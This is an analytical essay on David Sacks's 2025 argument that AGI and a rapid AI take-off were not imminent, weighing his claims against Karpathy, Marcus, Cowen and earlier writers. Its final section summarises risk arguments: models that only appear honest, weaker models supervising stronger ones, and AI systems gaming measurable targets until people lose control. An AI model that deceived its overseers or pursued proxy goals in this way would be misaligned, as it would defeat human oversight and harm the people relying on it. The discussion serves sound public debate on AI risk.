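# David Sacks's 2025 argument that artificial general intelligence was not imminent

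## David Sacks, GPT-5 and the dispute of August 2025

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then President Donald Trump's special adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency, wrote on the social network X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is his word for people who warn that advanced AI could bring catastrophe. Two days earlier OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released its model GPT-5. Sacks argued that the best models of several competing companies were now about equally good, whereas the warnings had assumed that one model would race ahead of the rest. The post drew wide attention, partly because its author helped to write American AI policy. It also addressed a subject of sharp disagreement among people who work on AI, which is how soon, if ever, machines will do most of the intellectual work that people do.

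### An investor in the White House

Sacks was chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal, founded the workplace messaging company Yammer, which Microsoft bought in 2012, and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. He is also one of the four hosts of *All-In*, a popular podcast about technology, business and politics. In December 2024, Trump picked him for a new job overseeing AI and cryptocurrency policy, and also to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts (McKenzie, *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*, 2024).

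In an executive order of January 2025, Trump told Sacks, as special adviser, and two other senior officials to produce a national AI plan within 180 days. Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks also presided over a loosening of the Biden administration's limits on AI chip sales to China.

Sacks did all this part-time as a "special government employee", a status that allows at most 130 days of work in any twelve months. Because the limit applies to days worked, he could hold the post from January 2025 until March 2026 while remaining a partner at Craft Ventures. He then stayed on as co-chair of the science council. Trump had appointed him to that role in January 2025, but the White House did not name the council's new members until March 2026, according to *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology* (Zeitzer, 2026).

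Critics objected that Sacks was shaping the rules for an industry in which he invested. On taking office, he and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to a government ethics memo described by Weiss (2025) in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. The firm also moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI, two companies that build AI models. The watchdog group Revolving Door Project, in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), still described him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who had steered policy to the industry's benefit.

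This is a reason to test his claims against evidence from people with less at stake, though it doesn't settle whether he was right about AI. The same caution applies to executives who say AGI is imminent. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that talk of imminent human-level AI helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars.

### The terms of the argument

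An AI model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text and other data to answer questions and carry out tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time; in August 2025 the main ones came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. One model may lead on a programming benchmark and trail on a science one, so which model is best often depends on the test.

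Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. Goldman traces the term to a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. In the early 2000s, a group of researchers that included Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defined it as AI that can do any mental task that a competent human can do reliably. Others have since required it to match the best human expert in every field. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people "at most economically valuable work".

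These differences affect the dispute because people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about how close AGI is. A system might draft contracts and write software as well as an ordinary professional but be unable to learn a new job over several months, as a new employee would. Someone applying the economic test might say that AGI had nearly arrived, while someone who requires expert performance at every task could say that it was far away.

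Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI is far more capable than any person in nearly every field. One proposed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. In a milder version, human researchers use AI tools to work faster but still run the research. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the help AI was then giving researchers a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, though he acknowledged that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code by itself (Fortune, 2025). Much of the later argument is about how far the milder version has gone and whether it grows into the stronger one.

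"Take-off" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people distinguish slow take-offs from rapid ones. In a slow take-off, software at an accounting firm might take over the bookkeeping one year, tax returns a year or two later, and audits some years after that. The partners would have time to retrain their staff, rival firms would buy similar software, and the change would show up in the economy well before it was complete. In a rapid take-off, software that needed a junior accountant's help in March might be better by May than every accountant, programmer and chip designer in the country. Its owner might be far ahead before anyone else understood what had happened.

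Sacks's post argued against a rapid take-off. A slow take-off could lead to the same result over years, with several companies advancing more or less together, so evidence against a sudden leap by one company is not automatically evidence against AGI.

### From January to August 2025

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that "powerful AI", the term he preferred, could arrive by 2027. In April, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted AGI within three to five years. Goldman collected these remarks in late August. By then the mood had changed, and Altman had called AGI "not a super-useful term".

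Sacks, too, spoke of extraordinary progress that spring. In the 2 May episode of All-In, *Trump's First 100 Days, Tariffs Impact Trade, AI Agents, Amazon Backs Down* (2025), his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that businesses were growing disillusioned with the AI products they had bought. Sacks disagreed and, according to Speak AI's transcript, went on to predict "a million x increase" within four years.

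He reached the figure by multiplying three trends. He said the models' algorithms were improving by a factor of three to four each year, and the chips that run them at about the same rate. He said data centres were also growing at about that rate, with the largest clusters having gone from about 100,000 chips to 300,000 and heading for a million. A factor of three to four each year comes to roughly ten in two years and a hundred in four. Multiplying a hundredfold gain in each of the three trends (100 × 100 × 100) gives a millionfold gain, which he expected by about the end of Trump's term in January 2029.

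The arithmetic is correct for the rates Sacks gave. Growth of three times a year gives a product of about 530,000 after four years, and four times a year gives nearly 17 million. The rates were conversational estimates, and he introduced several of them with "I don't know". The million refers to the combined effect of better software, better chips and more chips, not to a machine a million times as intelligent. Sacks expected some of the gain to lower prices, some to raise the ceiling on what the best models can do, and the rest to increase the amount of AI available to the economy.

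This forecast conflicts less with the August post than it seems to. Each of the three trends can continue without any AI improving itself. Any sufficiently rich company can buy chips and data centres, so one would expect several companies to advance quickly at a similar pace, which is roughly what Sacks described three months later. He also took care to say in August that he was not denying the progress.

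He had also said in May that progress might be lopsided. Models were improving fastest at programming, he said, because a computer can check whether a program works, and the model can try many solutions and learn from the ones that succeed. Proofs serve the same purpose in mathematics, but legal work has no such automatic test. He guessed that developers would master the checkable subjects and then move on to the harder ones, but thought AI might become better than people in some fields and remain "childlike" in others.

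The tension between the two statements is over timing. If the models, the chips and the data centres each become a hundred times more powerful by early 2029, it is hard to be confident that AGI will arrive only well after that date. In August Sacks called AGI "overhyped", but he did not say when he expected it or how the May forecast affected his view of the timing.

On 10 June Sacks spoke at a conference that Amazon's cloud-computing business held in Washington. Amodei had recently warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Struyk reported in *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears* that Sacks rejected the forecast and complained of a "doomer cult". He thought AI might raise American economic growth to 4 or 5% a year and would replace pieces of jobs far more easily than whole ones.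 He also put China only three to six months behind the United States.

At the same event, Sacks predicted that agents, AI systems that take a series of actions on a user's behalf, would spread over the following six months to a year, according to Nextgov's *Trump's AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation* (2025). The trade publication CIO Dive reported that he also told the audience that the industry was losing a battle of perception to "AI doomerism" and should organise and speak out.

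Two months before GPT-5, Sacks already believed that the race was close, that people would keep a role in most work, and that the doomers were doing harm. In August he cited the new models as evidence for these views. This weakens the idea that GPT-5 changed his mind, though it has no bearing on whether that evidence was good.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, credited the plan to Sacks, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The plan called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and power supply, and the export of American AI to allies. It also backed open-source models, which outsiders can download and adapt, and proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. CSET judged that the plan focused "decidedly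 on near-term, actionable policies". Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks shared the stage at the launch with his *All-In* co-hosts, and that they interviewed guests including Vice President JD Vance and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

GPT-5 followed on 7 August. Expectations were high, since many people remembered the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in 2023 as a generational change, and about 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The new model ranked first on prominent leaderboards, but by margins that many observers considered small.

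Sacks posted his argument that Saturday, 9 August, in about 600 words headed "A best case scenario for AI?". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the text in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks did not name GPT-5, referring only to "the latest releases" of AI models. He qualified his argument, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* used his label for a situation neither too hot nor too cold. By the following Monday, *Fortune* had published a long article on the post, Lichtenberg's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025), which presented it as a case that people remained firmly in control.

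### The points in dispute

Sacks and his critics disagree on five questions. The first is whether the people he called doomers had predicted that one model would leave the others behind by a date that had already passed. The second is whether GPT-5 showed that progress was slowing, or only that one release had fallen short of very high hopes. The third is whether similar scores among the leading companies' models count against a rapid take-off, or whether the scores would look much the same until shortly before one began. The fourth is whether AI is already speeding up AI research, and by enough to matter. The fifth is how much of the work people must still set, steer and check, now that models can work for longer on their own.

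## Sacks's argument and the people who agreed with him

Sacks made two arguments in his post of 9 August, and either could be sound without the other. The first was that no runaway superintelligence was on its way, because AI companies were competing closely. The second was that forecasts of mass unemployment were exaggerated, because AI models need people to direct and check them.

### The argument from competition

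The warnings that Sacks set out to refute start with a leading model that uses its intelligence to improve itself. It leaves the others behind and quickly becomes what he called a "godlike superintelligence". His case against them, in the text that Marginal Revolution reproduced, has four steps:

1. The warnings of catastrophe depended on a rapid take-off of this kind.
2. In a rapid take-off the leading model would pull away, and no rival could overtake it.
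3. In August 2025 the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another with new versions, and the models were becoming more specialised.
4. The warnings were therefore wrong.

The strongest evidence here is that rival companies' models have overtaken one another, which Sacks noted "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". If one company's model doubled the speed of its research while a rival's made research only 50% faster, the leader would finish its next model first. That model would speed up research further, and the gap would widen with each round. If the rival still retakes the lead, something other than the models' intelligence, such as extra chips or a better training method, must be making more of a difference.

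Similar scores are weaker evidence, since companies can score about the same until just before one of them pulls ahead. Specialisation is also weaker evidence, because companies choose what to train their models for. Sacks mentioned differences in "personality, modes, coding and math", and some of these are product design choices.

Sacks's conclusion also depends on when the take-off was predicted to begin, and he gave no date and named no forecaster. A close race in August 2025 refutes a forecast that one model would have pulled away from the others by then. But someone who expected the take-off to begin in 2027 or 2030 would also have expected a close race in 2025.

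Sacks allowed that the race could change, and he wrote that there was "no guarantee" the models would stay so evenly matched. He was thinking of the market shrinking to a few companies once the current wave of investment ends, a commercial risk that has little to do with self-improving AI. With these qualifications, his observations support the claim that what the doomers feared had not happened by August 2025, which is much weaker than the claim in his opening sentence that they "were wrong".

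Readers took the post as a comment on GPT-5, although Sacks never named the model. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* cited the post as an example of how policymakers might misread a disappointing release. But Sacks wrote of "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and called the progress "the stuff of great engineering".

The description of GPT-5 as incremental came from people other than Sacks, including some who thought AI was advancing fast. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* says its writer was too hasty in first calling the model a "surprisingly incremental release". In *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) considered it an incremental improvement on OpenAI's previous models but a very large one on the original GPT-4. Sacks did not take part in the *All-In* episode that discussed a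 "GPT-5 flop", so his co-hosts' opinions there should not count as his.

After Elon Musk replied to the post, Sacks added what Axios called a "mea culpa". It seems to have been an apology for the post's length, since Axios followed it with a joke about "Smart Brevity", its terse house style. Sacks made essentially the same argument again in November.

### Many models instead of one

Sacks took part of the argument from Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor and former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He quoted Srinivasan's observation that "many models from many factions" had reached similar capabilities. Srinivasan expected this to produce a balance of power between groups of people using AI, "rather than a single dominant AGI" that destroys everyone.

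The same passage appears in Srinivasan's *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*. The title compares a world of many strong models to a religion with many gods. Srinivasan wrote that "there is no AGI, there are many AGIs", so he was objecting to the idea of a single all-powerful system. Someone could agree with him and still believe that AI will soon do most intellectual work.

Sacks said that five major American companies were competing at the frontier but did not list them. Lichtenberg, unsure which five he meant, named eight American companies doing frontier work: Meta, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The exact number matters little to the argument, as long as several of them can take the lead.

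Competition also mattered to Sacks because he thought the most likely AI dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that censors what people can read. He cited the Twitter Files, internal documents about content moderation that journalists published after Musk bought the company. A government would find it harder to control information through several strong companies than through one.

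Open-source models were a further safeguard in his view. He claimed, without giving a source, that they provide "80-90% of the capability at 10-20% of the cost". Taken literally, that is four to nine times as much capability per dollar. But how much a customer gains from a cheaper, weaker model depends on the task. A shop might be happy to use one to sort customer emails, while a law firm might lose more from one missed clause than it saved in a year.

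Sacks also expected the money to be spread out, not all captured by a single superintelligence. Start-ups would build products on top of general-purpose models to solve the problems of particular trades. He called these "last mile" problems, after the final stretch of a delivery route, which is often the most awkward part.

### Objectives, checking and jobs

The other half of the post was about what people still had to do. Sacks wrote that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". In machine learning, an objective function is the quantity that training is meant to increase or reduce, such as the number of correct answers. Sacks was using the term loosely, and by setting an objective function he meant deciding what is worth doing.

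He added that models need context and detailed instructions, and that someone must check the output and usually repeat the process several times before the result has business value. Srinivasan described this as AI working "middle-to-middle", while people work end to end. For example, an architect might ask a model for ten floor plans, but she has to find out what the client wants beforehand and check afterwards that the plans are workable.

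Tyler Cowen, an economist, had shared Srinivasan's idea two months earlier in *Balaji on AI* (2025), on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. Srinivasan argued there that if AI makes the middle of a task cheap, businesses will spend more of their money on the two ends, prompting and verifying.

In his longer essay, Srinivasan used this to explain why AI was more useful for pictures than for long texts. A person can judge an image at a glance, but checking many pages of generated prose or code takes a lot of work. He also argued that today's AI amplifies the intelligence of whoever uses it, so better writers get better results. He conceded that "it's possible that these limitations are overcome in the future". "Middle-to-middle" therefore described AI at the time, and he gave no reason why it must stay true.

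Sacks argued that because models needed so much direction, "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself", and that workers had more to fear from colleagues who used AI well than from AI. The similarity of the leading models doesn't support this conclusion. If five companies sold equally good software that could do an accountant's whole job, accountants would be no safer than if one company sold it, and they might be worse off because competition would lower the price.

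Lichtenberg reported some early evidence against Sacks. A survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas showed a 140% rise in layoffs in July 2025, with nearly half of them linked in some way to AI or "technological updates". One month's figures under such a broad label are weak evidence. Economists at the Federal Reserve thought AI would most likely boost productivity significantly, but warned that the boost might fade once everyone had adopted the technology, as happened with the light bulb.

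The hosts of *All-In* also disagreed about jobs. Sacks's co-host Jason Calacanis predicted that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with robots before 2030, though he later said 2035. Mowshowitz thought the earlier date was absurd unless superintelligence arrived first. He wondered whether Sacks would say Calacanis's prediction was already false and, if not, how Sacks could be confident that AGI was far away.

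### The Andreessen Horowitz interview

Sacks expanded on his argument in an interview with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in companies building AI models. The firm posted the episode on 3 November 2025 (a16z, *David Sacks*, 2025). Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay 2025*, reissued the same interview eight months later, on 16 July 2026, as part of a summer series.

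One of the hosts mentioned that Altman had said that week he expected automated AI researchers by 2028. The host also brought up *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of rapid progress, and asked Sacks where things stood. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), Sacks replied that people in Silicon Valley were "pulling back" from the idea that AGI was two years away. His example was Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who had just said it would take about a decade.

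A retreat of this kind had occurred, as Goldman described in August, but it was far from general. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, contrasted Karpathy with several prominent people who still expected very capable AI soon. Altman thought AI would surpass any human in any specialty by 2030, Amodei had recently predicted systems better than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and Musk expected AGI that year or the next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said on 31 August that companies could probably build such a system by the end of 2026.

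Even if most people in the industry had come to think AGI was further off, that would have shown only what they believed. How strongly it supported Sacks's argument would depend on why they changed their minds, and Sacks discussed only Karpathy's reasons.

Sacks also complained that it was "kind of unclear what people mean by AGI". He said people had used the term in a frightening way, to mean a superintelligence that would grow beyond human control. This is a much more demanding standard than OpenAI's economic definition, so evidence that no such superintelligence is near does not show that machines are far from doing most office jobs.

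Sacks's use of the "Goldilocks" label had changed a little since August, when he applied it to vigorous competition, as opposed to one company's dominance. Now he used it for a view between two stories that he said the press was telling at the same time, one about imminent superintelligence and the other about a bubble in which "the whole thing is fake". He thought progress was impressive and expected large gains in productivity.

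Sacks said that "we're not on that kind of recursive self-improvement track just yet". He described Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, overtaking ChatGPT and ChatGPT then overtaking Grok, with no model "completely" pulling away. One of his hosts added that there were about a dozen video-generating models, each the best at something different, such as memes, films or advertisements. This had surprised the host, who had expected the companies with the most data to win everywhere.

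Sacks was similarly cautious about agents. He doubted that anyone could tell an AI system to "sell my product" and leave it to work out the rest, and thought a sales representative who gave it one narrow task would probably do much better. He guessed that this would remain so "for a long time" and that the need for human thought was not going away. But he said he did not know whether anyone could predict what would happen "beyond five or 10 years".

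That last remark limits his forecast a good deal. A student who began a medical degree in 2025 would barely have finished specialist training ten years later, so Sacks offered some reassurance about the early part of her career but, by his own account, could not say much about the rest.

He also worried that the competition might not last. Internet search had ended up with one dominant company, and he feared that AI might end up with one or two. The only remedy he proposed was keeping open-source models available as an alternative. The best open-source models were then Chinese, and he called open source the only area of AI where the United States appeared to be behind.

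In August, Sacks had announced that the doomers had been wrong, but he later said that their fear of an imminent superintelligence was "already in the process of being refuted". He compared them to climate campaigners who, he claimed, had predicted ten years earlier that the whole world would soon be under water. He suspected that AI doomers would have discredited themselves in the same way "in a few years", which suggests that his August announcement was premature.

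### Whether an automated researcher presupposes AGI

Altman's forecast led Sacks to describe a route to superintelligence that he had heard from several people in the industry. In this scenario, models become smarter until a company can create a virtual AI researcher. The company then runs a million copies, which make progress so fast that they bring about the "singularity", a point after which AI improves beyond human understanding or control.

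Sacks saw a "sleight of hand" in the phrase "virtual AI researcher". A researcher has to choose an objective and change direction when an idea fails. An AI system might write the code to test a new training method, run the experiment and draw the graphs. But if the method is no better than the old one, somebody must decide whether to adjust it, abandon it or ask why everyone had expected it to work. Sacks believed that AI might become better than people at parts of this job, but that it would probably need a human researcher to use it as a tool.

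A machine that could do the whole job might therefore have to be AGI already. If so, Sacks argued, nobody can use virtual researchers to reach AGI, because creating them would require AGI. He said the usual account had the order "backwards", and that without this route "you're not going to get singularity".

The argument is right that "automated researcher" is an ambiguous term. Companies can use it for anything from a program that tunes a few settings to a system that could run a laboratory, and only something close to the latter would fit the story of a million tireless scientists. But the reasoning has gaps.

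AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. If AI did nine-tenths of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about ten times as fast, even without a complete virtual researcher. A weaker form of Sacks's point still holds, because the human tenth would then limit the speed, and further improvements in AI's share of the work could not raise the gain much beyond tenfold.

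AI research may also require less than general intelligence. Much of it is programming and experiments with measurable results, and Sacks himself had said in May that models were improving fastest at work that a computer can check. A system might learn to run machine-learning experiments while remaining bad at negotiating a lease. Sacks's argument is stronger if computers can check little of the judgement involved in research, which is still an open question.

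The larger problem with Sacks's argument is that it counts against one route to AGI but not against the step from AGI to superintelligence. Even if he is right and companies reach AGI only through years of human research, better chips and larger data centres, they would then have a machine that could do a researcher's job, and they could run a million copies of it. His argument therefore gives no reason to rule out a singularity.

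Human researchers are not superintelligent, so a machine would not need to be superintelligent to replace one. Defining AGI as superintelligence, as Sacks did when he described how people use the word, would therefore not help.

Sacks made the argument tentatively. He was "a little bit skeptical" of Altman's claim, said "we'll see" several times, and accepted that 2028 would provide a test. He also suspected that companies made such claims to attract staff, "as opposed to actual predictions". That may be a good reason to discount a chief executive's confidence, but it isn't evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

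### Cowen and Krishnan

The people who agreed with Sacks did so for different reasons, and some agreed with only part of what he said. Cowen endorsed the post under the heading "David Sacks is correct", but he was no more disappointed by GPT-5 than Sacks was. In Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025), he had written, "I am a big fan." After early access to the model, he considered it his best learning tool and found it much better than o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, on the subjects that interested him. He had asked it about Irish coinage disputes of 1724 and the historical roots of different kinds of Buddhism, and reported that it was "very accurate on cuisine in northern Ghana".

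Cowen endorsed Sacks's post and wrote that GPT-5 did not show the more extreme scenarios to be correct, "quite the contrary". He meant both utopian and destructive scenarios. He called some of the replies to Sacks "rather unconvincing" but did not explain why.

Cowen's position shows that someone can be very impressed by a model and still doubt that a take-off is near. But his tests have little bearing on that doubt. A model that knows a great deal about Ghanaian cooking may be an excellent teacher, but one can't tell from its answers whether it can help design its successor.

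Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He was ruling out AGI's early arrival by any route, and so went further than Sacks, who in August had called AGI "overhyped" and argued against one particular way of reaching it.

He promised to write about the subject separately. When Mowshowitz discussed the remark soon after the end of August, he was still waiting for a full explanation and complained that the only reason anyone had heard so far was GPT-5. A commentator who posts as Prinz objected that this gave too much weight to a name, since OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5" four months earlier, or saved the name for a stronger reasoning model that might have been ready four months later.

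Mowshowitz thought Krishnan's view reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, since GPT-5 gave some indication of what OpenAI was preparing. He learned much less from it about the next five years, which matter more for policy. In an earlier post, *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment*, he had also pointed out that the administration settled on its approach to AI well before GPT-5's release.

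### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy's reasons were technical, and he gave them in much more detail. He had helped found OpenAI and had led AI work at the carmaker Tesla. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained why he expected the "decade of agents" rather than the year of agents. He had in mind an agent that a company could take on like an employee or an intern. He said companies did not yet hire such agents because "they just don't work".

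Karpathy said that AI agents were not intelligent enough, could not handle images, sound and other kinds of information well enough, and were poor at operating a computer. He said they also lacked continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills on the job. An intern who hears on Monday that a client hates phone calls will remember it on Friday. A model can use information in the current conversation, which Karpathy compared to working memory, but it does not retain that information permanently. He likened what a model learned in training to a "hazy recollection" of documents read a year ago.

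Karpathy's experience with coding agents supported the same view. He had found them unhelpful for the nanochat project, and Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quoted his explanation to Patel. Karpathy said the agents were good at routine code, which has countless examples on the internet, but kept misinterpreting nanochat's unusual structure because they had memorized the typical way of doing things too well.

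Willison, a programmer, agreed that agents able to replace an employee would not arrive in 2025. He also thought useful coding agents were "here already". People disagreed about whether 2025 was the year of agents partly because they meant different things by "agent".

Karpathy had also seen researchers try to build complete agents too early. In the 2010s many of them, including his colleagues at OpenAI, trained systems to play video games by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds. He worked instead on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It failed because a system that presses keys at random rarely earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Later developers made progress by starting from a language model that already contained a great deal of knowledge about the world. Karpathy suspected that agents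 still lacked other necessary parts.

Patel asked Karpathy why this would take ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy said he had watched predictions succeed and fail for about 15 years. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and he said, "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". He described in detail what agents lacked, but his ten-year estimate was a well-informed person's guess.

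Sacks reported the estimate as "at least a decade". He also concluded from the interview that human and artificial intelligence would complement each other, because people do not learn mainly by reinforcement. Karpathy did think that people use little reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks. He compared language models, which imitate what people have written, to "ghosts", and contrasted them with animals, which evolution has equipped with much of what they need at birth. But he thought it possible to make the models more like animals over time and said that "we should be doing that". If that works, the difference Sacks relied on will shrink.

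Karpathy and Sacks also differed in their expectations for the economy. Sacks had suggested in June that AI might raise American growth to 4 or 5% a year. According to Patel's summary, Karpathy expected AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual growth of the past two and a half centuries. Both men expected gradual change, but economists might struggle to detect the change Karpathy expected in the growth figures.

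After the interview spread, Karpathy objected to being seen as gloomy. Roytburg reported that Karpathy called himself five to ten times more pessimistic than many public forecasts, but Karpathy wrote on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". Sacks had cited him to show that the excitement was fading, but Karpathy still expected AGI by about 2035.

### Marcus and the limits of scaling

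Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's methods, had the lowest opinion of GPT-5. "We have reached a point of diminishing returns," he wrote after its release, as Transformer reported. In a *New York Times* essay quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that the model failed simple mathematics questions, could not count reliably and gave absurd answers to old riddles.

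Marcus blamed scaling, the main method companies had used for years to improve language models. It means using more data, more computing power and larger models. Scaling laws, the regularities that encouraged this approach, relate a model's performance to its size and training. Marcus argued that these laws are generalisations from past results and, unlike a law of physics, might stop holding. He had made that argument in a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and he now wrote that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam".

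Mowshowitz replied that GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, because OpenAI had designed it for efficiency and had not made it much larger. He also pointed to how much models had improved since Marcus first said progress was hitting a wall. He argued that the riddles were written to resemble famous ones but have different answers, and that people seldom meet such trick questions in ordinary use.

Marcus and Sacks agreed that artificial general intelligence was not imminent, but they viewed the industry differently. Sacks praised the engineering and thought the talk of a bubble was exaggerated, whereas Marcus thought GPT-5 was bad news for investors who had bet on language models. Sacks also inferred from the progress of several companies that no single one would dominate. Marcus thought the companies were close together because they were all pursuing the same mistaken approach.

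They agreed less about timing than they appeared to. Marcus wrote in the essay that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote", and later clarified that he thought 2029 "awfully unlikely" and expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2040 counting from 2025. Karpathy's estimate of a decade falls within that range. Mowshowitz thought the 8-to-15-year estimate sensible but asked why anyone would find it comforting. He wrote that if machines as capable as human experts were likely within 15 years, that still seemed "pretty imminent".

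## Whether the forecasts of danger had been refuted

Sacks's first claim was about other people's predictions, but he described only one version of them, in which a single model improves itself and leaves every rival behind. By 2025 people had been writing about dangerous AI for sixty years. They disagreed about when it would arrive, how suddenly, and how many competitors would be building it, and some of the best-known warnings did not involve a runaway leader.

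### Why people worried

The argument for taking the danger seriously begins with how companies make AI models. Developers train a model on examples and rewards, rather than writing out rules for its behaviour, and then watch what it does. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, explains that a company can write a document describing how its model should behave and train the model on it, but cannot check whether the training worked. An honest model and a model that has learned to look honest may give the same answers in every test.

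People can live with this problem as long as they can check a model's work. But in the story, by April 2027 the newest model does in a day what people need several days to check, so its makers use an older, weaker model to help supervise it. They are also starting to use the new model to train its successor, so an unnoticed fault could pass from one generation to the next.

None of this requires one company to be far ahead. Competition may even increase the danger, because a company that stops for six months of testing could lose its place. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the story's co-author Scott Alexander, describes an arms race in which the United States and China both cut corners on safety. Sacks saw five evenly matched companies as a safeguard against censorship and monopoly, but they might provide that safeguard and still be dangerous. Competition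 on fares, for example, makes it hard for airlines to overcharge passengers but gives them no reason to spend more on maintenance.

Sacks came closest to answering the forecasts of danger when he wrote that models do not set their own objectives. If that stayed true of much more capable models, the danger would be smaller, though a model could still pursue an objective its makers had given it by mistake. The case for worry is also incomplete, because it explains how people might lose control of AI but does not show how likely that is.

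### Good, Bostrom and Christiano

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined such a machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued, without reference to rival companies, that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. The better machine could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

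Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. That prediction had failed nearly 25 years before GPT-5. The failure shows that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it is not evidence about what such a machine would do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to what Sacks described. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he expressed the speed of a system's improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If the system does most of the work itself, the effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling at fixed intervals, as long as each improvement is as easy as the last. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to its intelligence, the system improves at a steady pace and there is no explosion. The speed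 of a take-off therefore depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out, which nobody knew in 2014.

Bostrom thought a take-off was more likely to last anywhere from minutes to years than decades. He also argued that a fast one could give a single project a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. This depends on the size of the lead relative to the length of the take-off. A company two months ahead would finish before its nearest rival began if the passage to superintelligence took a week, but its lead would hardly matter if the passage took ten years. The theory does not require a large gap beforehand, because the leader pulls away during the take-off. Bostrom also discussed worlds with several competing powers. He set no date of his own, but he reported surveys in which experts gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040, and he thought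 they should have given more probability to later dates.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed that AI would advance in a sudden leap. *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy usually grows about 3% a year, which takes more than twenty years to double output, so even Christiano's "slow" take-off would be faster than any growth in economic history. He reasoned that, because many groups want to profit from AI, the world will already be using a slightly worse system before anyone builds an extremely capable one.

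This did not reassure Christiano. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described people gradually losing control as many AI systems become skilled at pursuing targets that are easy to measure, such as a lower rate of reported crime, at the expense of what people actually want. Sacks ended his post, as reproduced by Marginal Revolution, by calling healthy competition good news "that the Doomers did not expect", but Christiano had expected it seven years earlier.

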